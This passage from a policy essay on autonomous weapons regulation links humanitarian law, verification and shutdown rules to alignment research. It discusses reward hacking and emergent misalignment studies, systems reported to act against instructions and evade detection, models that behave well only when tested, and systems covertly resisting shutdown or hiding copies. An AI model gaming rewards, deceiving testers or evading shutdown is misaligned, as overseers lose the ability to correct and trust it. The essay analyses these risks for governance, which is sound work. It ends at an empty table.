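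A classifier may also give no warning that its training doesn't cover an image. In another of Shaya's experiments, some vehicles had training images only from an angle 45 degrees away from the test angle, while the rest had images from both angles. The network misidentified 89.5% of the test images of the first group as vehicles from the second. Shaya suggests that a system should refer an image to a human analyst when the nearest training images are from a very different angle. A weapon that is out of contact can't do this, but its designers could program it not to attack in such cases.

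Whether the frozen classifier has a misaligned goal depends partly on how "misaligned goal" is defined. Langosco and colleagues note that wrong goals are hard to tell apart from a lack of capability in systems that only learn to label examples. The classifier only sorts pictures, but the munition that carries it still navigates well, finds a vehicle and hits it, much as the CoinRun agent still jumped over obstacles on its way to the wrong place. The choice of definition makes no difference to the farmers, and the makers would need more varied training images in either case.

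Other clauses deal with this weapon better than a ban on learning. The December text recommends that states test autonomous weapons using realistic simulations of the places where they will operate. Testers would find the fault within minutes if they simulated the farming district, but not if they simulated another training ground.

### The case against learning in the field

There are still good reasons to restrict field learning. Tests and legal reviews apply to the version of the weapon that the reviewers examined. The December text asks states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. But if 200 drones each learn separately during a day's fighting, by evening there may be 200 versions that no reviewer has seen.

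Learning can also change behaviour quickly. Jose and Stastny's standard training run had only 24 steps, with four problems at each, and in the runs where the model took up cheating, it was cheating almost every time by the end. A drone that learned from its own results could go wrong similarly. If large fireballs counted as successes, it might come to choose fuel lorries over tanks. An enemy who worked this out could draw its attacks towards a hospital by parking fuel lorries outside.

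Bakman and colleagues' results suggest that inspecting the drone's recordings before it learns from them would not be a reliable safeguard. Their training examples were all acceptable in context, but the models still got worse at something else. They conclude that developers have to test a model after training because the data alone do not show how it will behave. Developers have no opportunity to run such a test on a drone that updates itself in flight.

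But a complete ban on later learning would also prevent learning that corrects mistakes made in training. In *CoinRun*, a second agent kept learning after the coins had moved and learned to go back for the coin, even though it received no information about rewards. Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with about 200 good examples. The munition in the farming district needs the same kind of correction, and an army that could never update it would have to withdraw it or accept its mistakes.

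The most sensible rule is probably to let engineers retrain a weapon, test the new version in the conditions where the army will use it, and then freeze it until the next review. Measure 7C allows this, but it might also let a drone in flight change how it recognises tanks. A rule based on changes to target recognition would be stricter and easier for an engineer to apply.

### Whose expectations?

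China does not say whose expectations count. The designer usually knows the most about what the weapon could learn, so is the hardest to surprise. A designer could also avoid the ban by stating expectations so broadly that no tactic would exceed them, for example by writing that a swarm "may develop any tactic".

The commander's expectations matter more for the law, because the commander must judge whether an attack will be lawful. Similarly, under the December text, "those responsible for their use" should be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. But a poorly trained commander might be surprised by a weapon that was working as designed. The same type of weapon could then be acceptable in one unit but not in another.

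A reviewer who did not build the weapon has less reason to make the expectations vague and can write them down before testing. This would make the criterion much easier to apply, although the reviewer would still depend on the designer for information.

Experts can be wrong as well. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent emergent misalignment by first training their model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They had good reason to expect this to work, and the model did express the new belief, even when challenged. After it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined measure of misalignment, while models that had learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A reviewer who had relied on what the model said about cheating would have expected the documents to reduce misalignment.

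Measuring whether a weapon has exceeded expectations requires stating those expectations as numbers. A reviewer might predict that a drone will misidentify no more than 2 vehicles in 100 after a day of learning. If it then misidentifies 9 in a test of 100, the prediction was almost certainly wrong, because a drone with a true error rate of 2% would make 9 or more errors in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

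Even then, the drone might not meet China's definition, which refers to a device that can "expand its functions and capabilities". Read literally, this criterion covers only unexpected improvements, so it would exclude a drone that becomes unexpectedly worse at telling tractors from tanks. People near the tractors would be safer if the rule covered any large departure from the prediction, whether the weapon's performance improved or declined.

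The choice of test matters just as much. The CoinRun agent would have met every expectation as long as the coin stayed on the right. Dubiński and colleagues' models would have passed a review that used only ordinary questions. A reviewer therefore has to make predictions for conditions that differ from training, including some the designer did not suggest.

Such predictions would be useful whether or not a weapon learns in the field. The makers of the frozen classifier expected it to be right 95% of the time. In the farming district it correctly labels 68 of 1,000 vehicles (19 military and 49 civilian), or 6.8%.

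## Are indiscriminate effects an alignment failure?

If a munition attacks farmers' vehicles because its classifier has learned to recognise dirt roads, it has a fault that alignment researchers would find familiar. A lawyer would call the attack indiscriminate, and might call the weapon indiscriminate too. But armies can also cause indiscriminate harm with weapons that do exactly what their commanders want, so the legal fault and the technical one often occur separately.

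### What makes an attack indiscriminate

The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* sets out a rule of customary law under which an attack is indiscriminate if it meets any one of three conditions. The first is that the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. This condition does not depend on the weapon (ICRC, 2014), so a gunner who fires shells towards a town without choosing a target meets it even with an accurate gun. The second is that the attacker uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Carnahan's *Weapons* gives the example of the V-2 rocket, which Germany could not aim at anything smaller than a city. The third is that the weapon's effects cannot be limited as IHL requires, as when an attacker releases a disease over a barracks and it spreads to civilians.

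The same definition appears in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. States adopted the article containing it by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against because it thought such a complex paragraph would hamper defence against an invader, but it entered no reservation to the definition when it ratified the treaty. The CCW's protocols on mines also use the definition but omit the part about effects that nobody can limit.

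Bombing a whole district to hit a barracks and an arms depot is also indiscriminate if the two are clearly separate, according to the ICRC's *Indiscriminate attacks*. Aiming a missile at a crowded market breaks a different rule in the same article, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, which forbids making civilians the object of attack. The missile may hit only what it was aimed at, but the attacker has chosen an unlawful target.

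### The weapon or the way an army uses it

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it or limit its effects. An army can also use a lawful weapon indiscriminately. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, says Iraq did this with its Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War. The missiles were inaccurate, but Iraq could have lawfully fired them at troops in open desert, though not at cities. Carnahan recounts that the US Department of Defense told Congress the missiles themselves were indiscriminate. The attacks on cities were unlawful under both views, but only Schmitt's would allow an army to use the missile against other targets.

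The same disagreement affects autonomous weapons. Schmitt considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature only if people could not use it discriminately in any of its intended circumstances. By this test, even a weapon that cannot tell a tank from a tractor could be lawful in a remote desert. The ICRC applies a stricter test, under which people must be able to use the weapon lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances. If an army planned to use this weapon in both deserts and towns, the weapon would pass Schmitt's test but fail the ICRC's.

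It is also unclear how specific a "specific military objective" has to be. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) describes a workshop where 27 legal experts disagreed about this. Some thought it could be a class of targets, such as tanks, while others thought it had to be one particular target, which would make most autonomous weapons unlawful because their users don't choose the particular target. The broader reading fits existing practice better, since navies already use guns that fire at any incoming missile. But IHL sets no minimum accuracy for recognising targets, so even under that reading each army has to decide how many mistakes to accept.

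### China's narrower phrase

China's fourth characteristic, killing "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", is harder to meet than any part of the legal definition. Using a weapon that attacks every vehicle and ignores people on foot would be indiscriminate on a busy road, but China's criterion would not cover it.

China's phrase also describes only the weapon's target selection. A drone might identify enemy soldiers perfectly and infect them with a contagious disease. Nobody could limit the effects, but the drone would not be killing regardless of target. China's 2018 phrase, "indiscriminate effect", would have covered this drone better.

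In Schmitt's view, even a weapon that kills regardless of target could have a lawful use if its user could keep it away from civilians. This exception makes little difference to China's proposed ban, because a banned weapon would also be impossible to terminate and would develop in ways nobody expected, which would make it very hard to confine.

### An obedient weapon can be indiscriminate

Whether a weapon distinguishes between targets is largely independent of whether it stops on command. The table gives an example of each combination.

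| | Strikes only the military target | Strikes military targets and civilians without distinction |
|---|---|---|
| **People can stop it** | A naval gun that fires only at incoming missiles and stops when its crew switches it off | A drone swarm that attacks every vehicle in a city on its commander's orders, and would break off at once if told to |
| **People cannot stop it** | A torpedo with no receiver that homes in on the sound of one class of enemy warship | A V-2 rocket falling on a city |

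A torpedo that had a receiver but ignored orders to turn back would also hit only the right ship. An alignment researcher would worry much more about that torpedo than about the one in the table. If the warship surrendered before impact, a lawyer would worry about both, because the commander could not call off either one.

More autonomy can make a weapon more discriminating. Carnahan describes an American cluster bomb, the CBU-87, that scatters 202 bomblets. If 95% explode as designed, about ten remain on the ground and can kill civilians for decades. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most such weapons, but the ICRC notes that it exempts those with fewer than ten submunitions if each one detects and engages a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself. The ICRC counts these sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons, so states accepted weapons that find their own targets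 as part of the remedy for indiscriminate effects.

### Controlling the effects

The ICRC's standard requires users "to be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons", according to the United Nations transcript, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself. For example, an artillery officer can't steer a shell in flight, but can choose where it lands and estimate the size of the blast. The ICRC saw this requirement as part of existing law, and agreed with New Zealand that people must both make a judgement about an attack and act on it. This standard has more in common with alignment research than the ban on indiscriminate weapons does.

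People have to write a target profile to direct an autonomous weapon. This is similar to what alignment researchers call "specification", which means describing a goal so that a machine following the description does what its designers meant. Specification is difficult because a machine can only use what it can measure. *Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) compares two Israeli munitions. The Harpy circles until it detects radar signals that match a stored library of enemy air defences, and aborts its attack if the radar stops emitting. The SPICE-250 can recognise targets by their appearance, using visible features as substitutes for the ones that matter legally. A hostile radar signal is probably a better substitute than the shape of a vehicle, because civilians rarely operate air-defence radars but often drive lorries like the army's.

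People are even harder to specify. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief wants to help the enemy, the theft counts as taking part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack the thief while it lasts. If the thief only wants to make money, soldiers may not attack. A camera could record the same actions in both cases. Governments also disagree on what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate, so an engineer could not write one profile that satisfied all four.

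Anticipating effects corresponds to the problem of goal misgeneralisation in unfamiliar conditions. The ICRC expects users to know how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect a weapon's sensors. It considers activating a weapon without knowing what besides enemy vehicles might trigger it an indiscriminate attack, "tantamount to blind firing". The commander who sent the frozen classifier to the farming district would therefore have broken the rule by not finding out how it treated tractors, even if no tractor passed.

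Researchers judge whether a system is misaligned by what it does or would do, whereas the ICRC's standard also depends on what the user understands. Even if a weapon had the right goal and pursued it reliably in every condition, the ICRC would call its use indiscriminate if the user had no evidence of this that they could check.

The ICRC concludes that weapons whose machine learning changes how they work during an attack are likely to be indiscriminate by nature, as are complex swarms whose behaviour emerges only in use. Bruun and colleagues found that experts disagreed about learning in the field. Several thought it made a weapon indiscriminate however an army used it, but a few thought it could make a weapon more reliable if the army first tested its ability to learn. The ICRC's conclusion is persuasive for a town, where a small change in behaviour could kill civilians, but less so for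 a stretch of ocean where a commander can be confident that a swarm will find only warships, even if the commander doesn't know which one it will attack first.

### Is this a stronger demand than corrigibility?

Control over effects is in some ways a weaker demand than corrigibility, because a weapon can meet it while ignoring every order. Suppose a munition attacks any vehicle it finds and never responds to a command to stop. It flies at 50 metres per second and carries fuel for 40 minutes, so it can travel at most 120 kilometres. An army launches it at a column of tanks in a desert, 150 kilometres from the nearest road or village. The commander can anticipate that it will hit only tanks, even though it is not corrigible. The ICRC would still want it to have a self-destruction mechanism and a backup.

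With fuel for two hours, the same munition could travel 360 kilometres and reach the village. The commander could try to limit its effects with a programmed boundary or an order to return, but both would depend on the software following those instructions. As weapons gain range and endurance, physical limits restrict their effects less, so corrigibility becomes more important to controlling them. The ICRC partly recognises this in saying that the rule of precautions may oblige a commander to choose a weapon that people can stop in time. But it also holds that a feature such as self-deactivation does not by itself satisfy the rule.

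Requiring control over a weapon's effects is stricter than requiring corrigibility when the weapon obeys orders but behaves unpredictably. A corrigible drone might report every strike honestly and stop as soon as its operator objected. But if the operator could not predict what it would attack, it might destroy a bus before the operator objected. IHL would still apply to that strike, even if the operator could then prevent another mistake.

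Corrigibility also covers matters that the ICRC's standard mostly leaves out, such as whether a machine can still be switched off in the future. IHL applies to each attack, so a commander could comply today while using a machine that was covertly making itself harder to switch off later. This hardly matters for a torpedo, which is used only once, but it would matter for a model that directed many attacks from a headquarters over a long period.

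### When the commander's intentions are unlawful

An unlawful attack is still unlawful when the weapon does exactly what its operator intends. In 2022 the US government accused Russia of war crimes in Ukraine, citing "numerous credible reports of indiscriminate attacks", according to Just Security's *The Prohibition on Indiscriminate Attacks*. Russian forces had bombarded cities such as Mariupol and Kharkiv with artillery, rockets, missiles and bombs. An autonomous weapon that always obeyed its operators would have carried out the same orders.

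Human Rights Watch warned in its report *Losing Humanity* that emotionless robots could serve dictators whose own troops might refuse to fire on civilians. Schmitt replied that emotions also drive people to commit atrocities, as in Rwanda and the Balkans. Schmitt is right that human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. But a commander who replaces a thousand soldiers with obedient drones no longer has to worry that some will refuse.

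An operator with lawful intentions can still order an attack on civilians by mistake. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner they believed was diving to attack them. The ship's computers correctly showed that the airliner was climbing. The weapon followed the crew's order, so better obedience would not have prevented the attack. A system that alerted the crew to the discrepancy might have helped, and such a system is closer to shutdown instructability.

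A weapon could also be unable to attack some targets and still stop whenever ordered to. Most of the experts Bruun and colleagues consulted thought engineers might be able to program a weapon to register doubt about whether a target is civilian. They wanted this only as a fail-safe, with people still making the decision. Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, considers a weapon that calls off any attack that raises a legal question it can't handle. This design would be the least technically demanding way to comply with the law after activation, but the weapon would have to call off an attack on a tank parked beside an empty barn, because even damage to the barn requires a proportionality judgement.

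Such a safeguard works only while the operator wants to keep it. A corrigible weapon accepts modification, so a commander who meant to attack a city could have engineers remove the restriction. A weapon that resisted modification would obstruct this commander, but also engineers trying to correct a restriction that wrongly classed ambulances as tanks. IHL avoids this dilemma by placing its duties on people, so the commander who ordered the attack is responsible for it even though the weapon obeyed.

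## Could these criteria be verified and anchor wider AI agreements?

Some of the Geneva criteria describe parts that a treaty inspector could find and test, such as a radio receiver or a timer. Others describe how software will behave in situations nobody has seen yet. Governments can promise each other more about the parts than about the behaviour, which affects whether a rule on weapons could become a starting point for wider agreements on AI.

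### What an inspector could check

A stop mechanism is fairly easy to verify. An inspector could send a drone the stop code and see whether its motor cuts out. Tracing the signal's path inside the drone would be just as important. If the receiver operates a separate switch that disarms the warhead, the drone's main software cannot override it. But if the signal goes to the main software, which controls the response, the test confirms that a means of termination exists but reveals little about whether the software would comply.

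Timers are also straightforward to check. A timer with its own battery should run much the same in a warehouse as in a battle, so an inspector could take a few hundred from stock, let them run and count the failures. The numerical limits in the CCW's mine protocol suit this kind of check.

An inspector could also read the maker's test records and repeat some of the trials, which takes little effort and can catch exaggeration. Suppose the records list a stop command's failure rate as 1 in 1,000, but it fails twice in 100 repeated trials. The records are very probably wrong, because a weapon with that failure rate would fail two or more times in only about 0.5% of 100-trial sets.

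Autonomy itself is much harder to inspect. The same drone can attack under a pilot's control or on its own, depending on its software. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite because silos are large and take a long time to build. But an army could install autonomous targeting software in a thousand drones overnight and remove it before the next inspection.

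Inspectors could partly solve this with a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of software that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. They would record the hash of the approved version and compare it with the software in weapons picked at random from military units. They would have to read the memory chips directly, since altered software could report the old hash. A matching hash proves only that the program is the same, so the classifier that had learned to recognise dirt roads would still pass.

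Armies would resist this kind of access because someone who can read target-recognition software can work out how to fool it, and knowing how a stop signal works helps an enemy jam it. A less intrusive scheme would have each weapon log the orders it received. The army would keep the logs secret but give their hashes to an international body the same day. If a strike later came under investigation, the army would hand over that one log, and the hash would show whether it had been edited since, but not whether it was accurate in the first place.

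### How many trials would it take?

Suppose a treaty required a weapon's stop command to fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the weapon meets the standard, testers need a run of successes so long that a weapon failing exactly once in 1,000 attempts would complete it no more than 5% of the time:

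0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 in all. A hundred successful trials show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

If each trial were a half-hour flight and the testers flew one drone at a time, 2,995 trials would take 62 days of nonstop flying. Testing receivers on a bench would be far quicker but would miss faults that appear only in flight, such as an antenna that loses the signal when the drone banks.

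The maker would also need a weapon much better than the standard. Even a weapon that fails once in 10,000 attempts, ten times better than required, would have at least one failure in 2,995 trials about 26% of the time. A weapon that only just meets the standard may still not be safe enough for the people below. If an army had to recall 500 such weapons at once, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would carry on.

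These figures assume that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the stop command never failed on the test range, but enemy jamming blocks it on one flight in 20. The real failure rate is then at least 5%, or 50 times the limit. Testers can use their own jammers, but the enemy will choose different ones.

The calculation is also of little use if a system behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software fully cleaned the exhaust only when it detected a laboratory emissions test. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. A dishonest weapon maker could program a drone to recognise the test range from its coordinates and obey every order there. All 2,995 trials would succeed, but they would provide no evidence of how the drone behaves elsewhere.

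A general model could produce a similar result even if its maker is honest, because training might teach it to behave well only in situations that look like tests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Inspectors could reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by disguising their tests or taking weapons from military units without warning.

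These difficulties are a good reason for a treaty to require a stop mechanism that the main software cannot affect. An inspector can then check a circuit instead of predicting what the software will decide. Someone must still send the stop signal in time, and the weapon must receive it.

### Military declarations

Several agreements already apply a criterion of stopping or human control to much more than autonomous weapons. One is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States drafted and the State Department launched in The Hague on 16 February 2023. By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* gives a later count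 of 47. Neither China nor Russia was among them.

The declaration covers all military AI, including the decision-support systems at headquarters that a clause on deactivating weapons would normally miss. It says states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to respond "by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. The February wording, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces, was firmer, saying that states "should design and engineer" military AI to have this ability. In the final text, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* dates to 9 November 2023, deactivation is only an example of a suitable safeguard.

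The final text has a more useful clause on learning. Under it, states should use monitoring or similar processes to ensure that, in military AI that keeps learning or updating, "critical safety features have not been degraded". An off switch is presumably one of these features, so the clause would cover learning that damages the means of controlling a system. That is closer to the alignment researchers' concern than China's "evolution" criterion is, and it is easier to test.

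The declaration is not legally binding, and the endorsing states made no arrangements to check on each other. Their systems should be auditable by "their relevant defense personnel", so each military audits itself. The states also promise to publish "appropriate information" about what they have done.

The United States launched its declaration at the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest "call to action" there. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which called for measures relating to "human judgment and control over the use of force", but China did not endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not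 sign.

The REAIM texts are not binding either, and support fell as they became more detailed. This gives reason to doubt that a vague agreement on human control will naturally develop into a precise one. But the summits are a small sample, and the United States had changed government in the meantime.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's agreement was significant because China had not endorsed the Seoul blueprint, which had called for human control over nuclear decisions two months earlier.

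The statement concerns the decision to launch. Operators generally cannot stop a nuclear missile once it is in flight, and neither president suggested adding a way to do so. A weapon can therefore be under human control in this sense even if nobody can recall it. That is acceptable for a nuclear launch order, where the dangerous decision comes at the start, but it would be a poor model for a drone that spends hours choosing its own targets.

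Nobody outside the two governments can easily check whether they keep this promise. They may keep it anyway, because neither has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. A government might still let AI filter the warnings that reach its president and then claim that a human made the decision.

Under Trump, the two countries at first dealt mainly with AI outside the nuclear field. Xi called for AI "under human control" during a visit to the White House in September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They nevertheless agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and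 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the week of the CCW Review Conference. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the outcome the next day, in an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His broader version was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and his narrower one was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

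Under the narrow version, a general could order an offensive and leave a swarm to choose every target in it. A single strike might not count as a major operation. Neither version requires anyone to be able to stop an operation after launch, and being "involved" requires less than being in control. The wording also comes from one government's account of a private meeting. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

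Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi on the same day for a "peace declaration", which repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Trump said separately that he and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails for AI. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not binding, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

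As an anchor for wider AI agreements, the Shenzhen understanding still has one advantage over China's five characteristics, because a precise version of it would restrict something that both armies may want to do. To make it precise, the two governments would have to decide what "major" and "involved" mean, and whether involvement continues after the launch.

### Civilian calls and commitments

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The leaders wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The signatories included Germany, Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, but not the United States or China.

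Türkiye's foreign minister also signed the call, less than three weeks after Türkiye's delegate in Geneva denied that customary law requires human control over weapons. The positions are technically consistent, because the call is a political statement and its recommendations mainly concern companies' safety procedures. But they show how easily a government can endorse human control of AI in general while opposing a specific duty for its own army.

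The leaders also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. None of the Geneva texts proposes anything comparable for weapons.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. It contains the most direct shutdown commitment of these texts. Developers of frontier models promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The promise also covers models still in training and models that developers use only internally. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

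Covering internal use is valuable, because a model could cause harm before its developer released it. But the commitment concerns only the means of termination, so a developer could comply by keeping the ability to cut power to its servers, even if its model had learned to hide copies of itself elsewhere. The text's examples of a fail-safe include "restrictions" and "pauses" as well as shutdowns. The phrase "within their control" excludes copies that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Elsewhere in the text, the signatories mention loss of control and misalignment as risks that a common framework for evaluating models should address, so that framework could include a test of compliance.

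The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first-day signatories as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. By the next day, the Dutch government's list had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. The word "verification" appears only in the Dutch copy, which lists it among the areas that urgently need results.

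The United States did not sign the declaration, although Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

Senior researchers from China and Western countries have proposed firmer limits through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on several red lines. One is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Another is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely to cross the other red lines.

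The red line on self-improvement resembles the Geneva clause on self-modification, since both depend on whether a human approved the change. The red line is stricter because it covers what a system can do as well as what it does. The red line on deception addresses the weakness in the test calculation, because test evidence means little if a system can fool its testers. But this red line depends on the same kind of evidence, since regulators would need a way to discover that a system was deceiving them.

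Campaigners took up the idea of red lines in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in 2025. It asked governments for a political agreement by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations support it. In September 2026, three civil-society groups used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Such a limit would serve roughly the same purpose for AI research as China's criterion on evolution was meant to serve for weapons. It would matter much more, because companies already use AI in their research.

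### The case for anchoring

Governments could start by banning a weapon that no army wants. They would give up little, so rivals might agree even when they trust each other on nothing else. They would also have little reason to cheat, so the lack of reliable inspection would matter less. The agreement would give them shared definitions and regular meetings. They could then extend the rule to weapons they find more tempting and to systems outside the armed forces.

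Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument about AI in general to the Security Council in September 2026. According to Xinhua, he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for verifying commitments and common tests for loss of control. A ban on machines that nobody can stop seems to be the same kind of narrow agreement.

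The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is the usual precedent, and China cites it. It bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and it does not provide for inspectors. Armies kept their other lasers, such as rangefinders, but must take feasible precautions against blinding people. More than 100 states have joined, including the United States, China and Russia.

But the protocol banned weapons that engineers knew how to build and some officers wanted. The US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser and cancelled it in October 1995, as negotiators were finishing the protocol. A Chinese company had advertised a portable laser for sale earlier that year. The protocol is therefore a better precedent for banning a realistic autonomous weapon than for banning one that meets all five of China's conditions.

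The protocol is also limited evidence that governments later extend narrow rules. In 2001 the parties to the CCW extended the convention and its existing protocols to civil wars, but they did not extend the ban to lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

Chemical and biological weapons are a stronger case. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war but allowed states to make and store them. States agreed to ban the development and possession of biological weapons in 1972, and did the same for chemical weapons in 1993, with international inspections. So states can strengthen a weak rule over time, but here it took 68 years, and armies used poison gas on a large scale in the meantime. Supporters of anchoring have to hope that AI develops slowly enough for states to strengthen an initial rule.

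### Why the anchor might not hold

A rule that applies to almost no weapon gives governments very little practice in applying it. If no army owns a weapon in the prohibited category, nobody has to dismantle one, design an inspection or argue over a doubtful case. Negotiators working on a later agreement about general AI would have a definition but no experience of using it.

China's definition would also transfer badly. Lethality and indiscriminate killing have no obvious equivalent for a model that runs a company's software. Such a model would rarely meet the criterion of "impossibility for termination", because people can almost always cut the power to a model in a data centre. An escaped copy running on unknown computers would meet it, but a ban that applied only then would come too late to prevent the escape. A rule for such models has to address whether the system obeys a shutdown command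 and whether people can act in time.

Lawmakers have deliberately separated civilian and military AI. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let their human overseers interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a safe halt, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence.

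Because of these exclusions, civilian rules don't cover military drones and a CCW protocol wouldn't cover data centres, which makes it harder for either to anchor the other. A company might sell the same model to a hospital and an air force, but have to prove that it can shut the model down only when the hospital is the user. Governments could remove the exclusions, but they created them to protect their freedom over defence and are unlikely to give that up for a symbolic ban.

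The November 2026 mandate requires the GGE to agree on an instrument by consensus, so a government that accepts the original ban can still block an extension of it. A narrower ban would need more extensions to anchor wider AI agreements, and any government could block each one.

Finally, a weak prohibition can make everything outside it look permitted. A government accused of using a dangerous swarm could reply that states had considered such weapons and prohibited only those that nobody can terminate, so its own swarm, which has a stop code, must be acceptable. This argument would be legally wrong, because IHL applies to every weapon whether or not a treaty names it, but it might still be politically effective.

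Drafters can reduce this risk. Under the CCW's preamble, civilians and combatants already remain protected by general principles of law in cases the convention doesn't cover. A new protocol could state that a weapon outside the prohibited category is not lawful for that reason alone, and could set a date for reviewing the definition. These clauses would help in a legal argument, but they can't give governments a reason to widen the ban.

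The case against anchoring wider AI agreements is stronger for China's cumulative definition than for a rule on stopping that already applies to some real weapons. For example, a limit on how long a drone may search without a working recall link would restrict armies now and give inspectors something to measure, and regulators could adapt the idea to other machines.

### Three places for a rule

A CCW protocol has the best chance of including the countries that matter most militarily, because the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel all belong to the convention. For the same reason, it would probably contain the weakest rule. It would apply only to weapons, and the convention has no tradition of inspection.

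States could instead write a treaty in another forum, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single government could block it. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument, and considers the choice of forum "less important than starting the process itself". Such a treaty could require timely deactivation without the qualifiers "as needed" or "where feasible".

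Its main weakness would be the absence of the largest military powers. The United States, China and Russia never joined the mine treaty, though it still changed the behaviour of many armies. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. A government that expects to fight an opponent with unrestricted autonomous weapons could make the same choice.

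A separate shutdown rule for all advanced AI would not have to start from weapons. Governments could make the Paris Call commitment binding and test whether systems comply. Data centres are large and stay in one place, so an inspector could order a shutdown drill and watch the power consumption fall. A developer could also run 2,995 simulated stop orders in software in a short time, while a weapons maker would need weeks of flights.

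Those simulations would have to be convincing, because a general model is more likely than a missile to recognise a test. A drill would also miss copies that the developer had not declared. Political agreement would be no easier to reach than in Geneva. *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the United States used the September Security Council meeting to oppose new international structures for governing AI. If governments excluded military systems, as they usually do, the rule would not cover the systems that are most dangerous when they fail to stop.

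| | CCW protocol | Treaty from another forum | Shutdown rule for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
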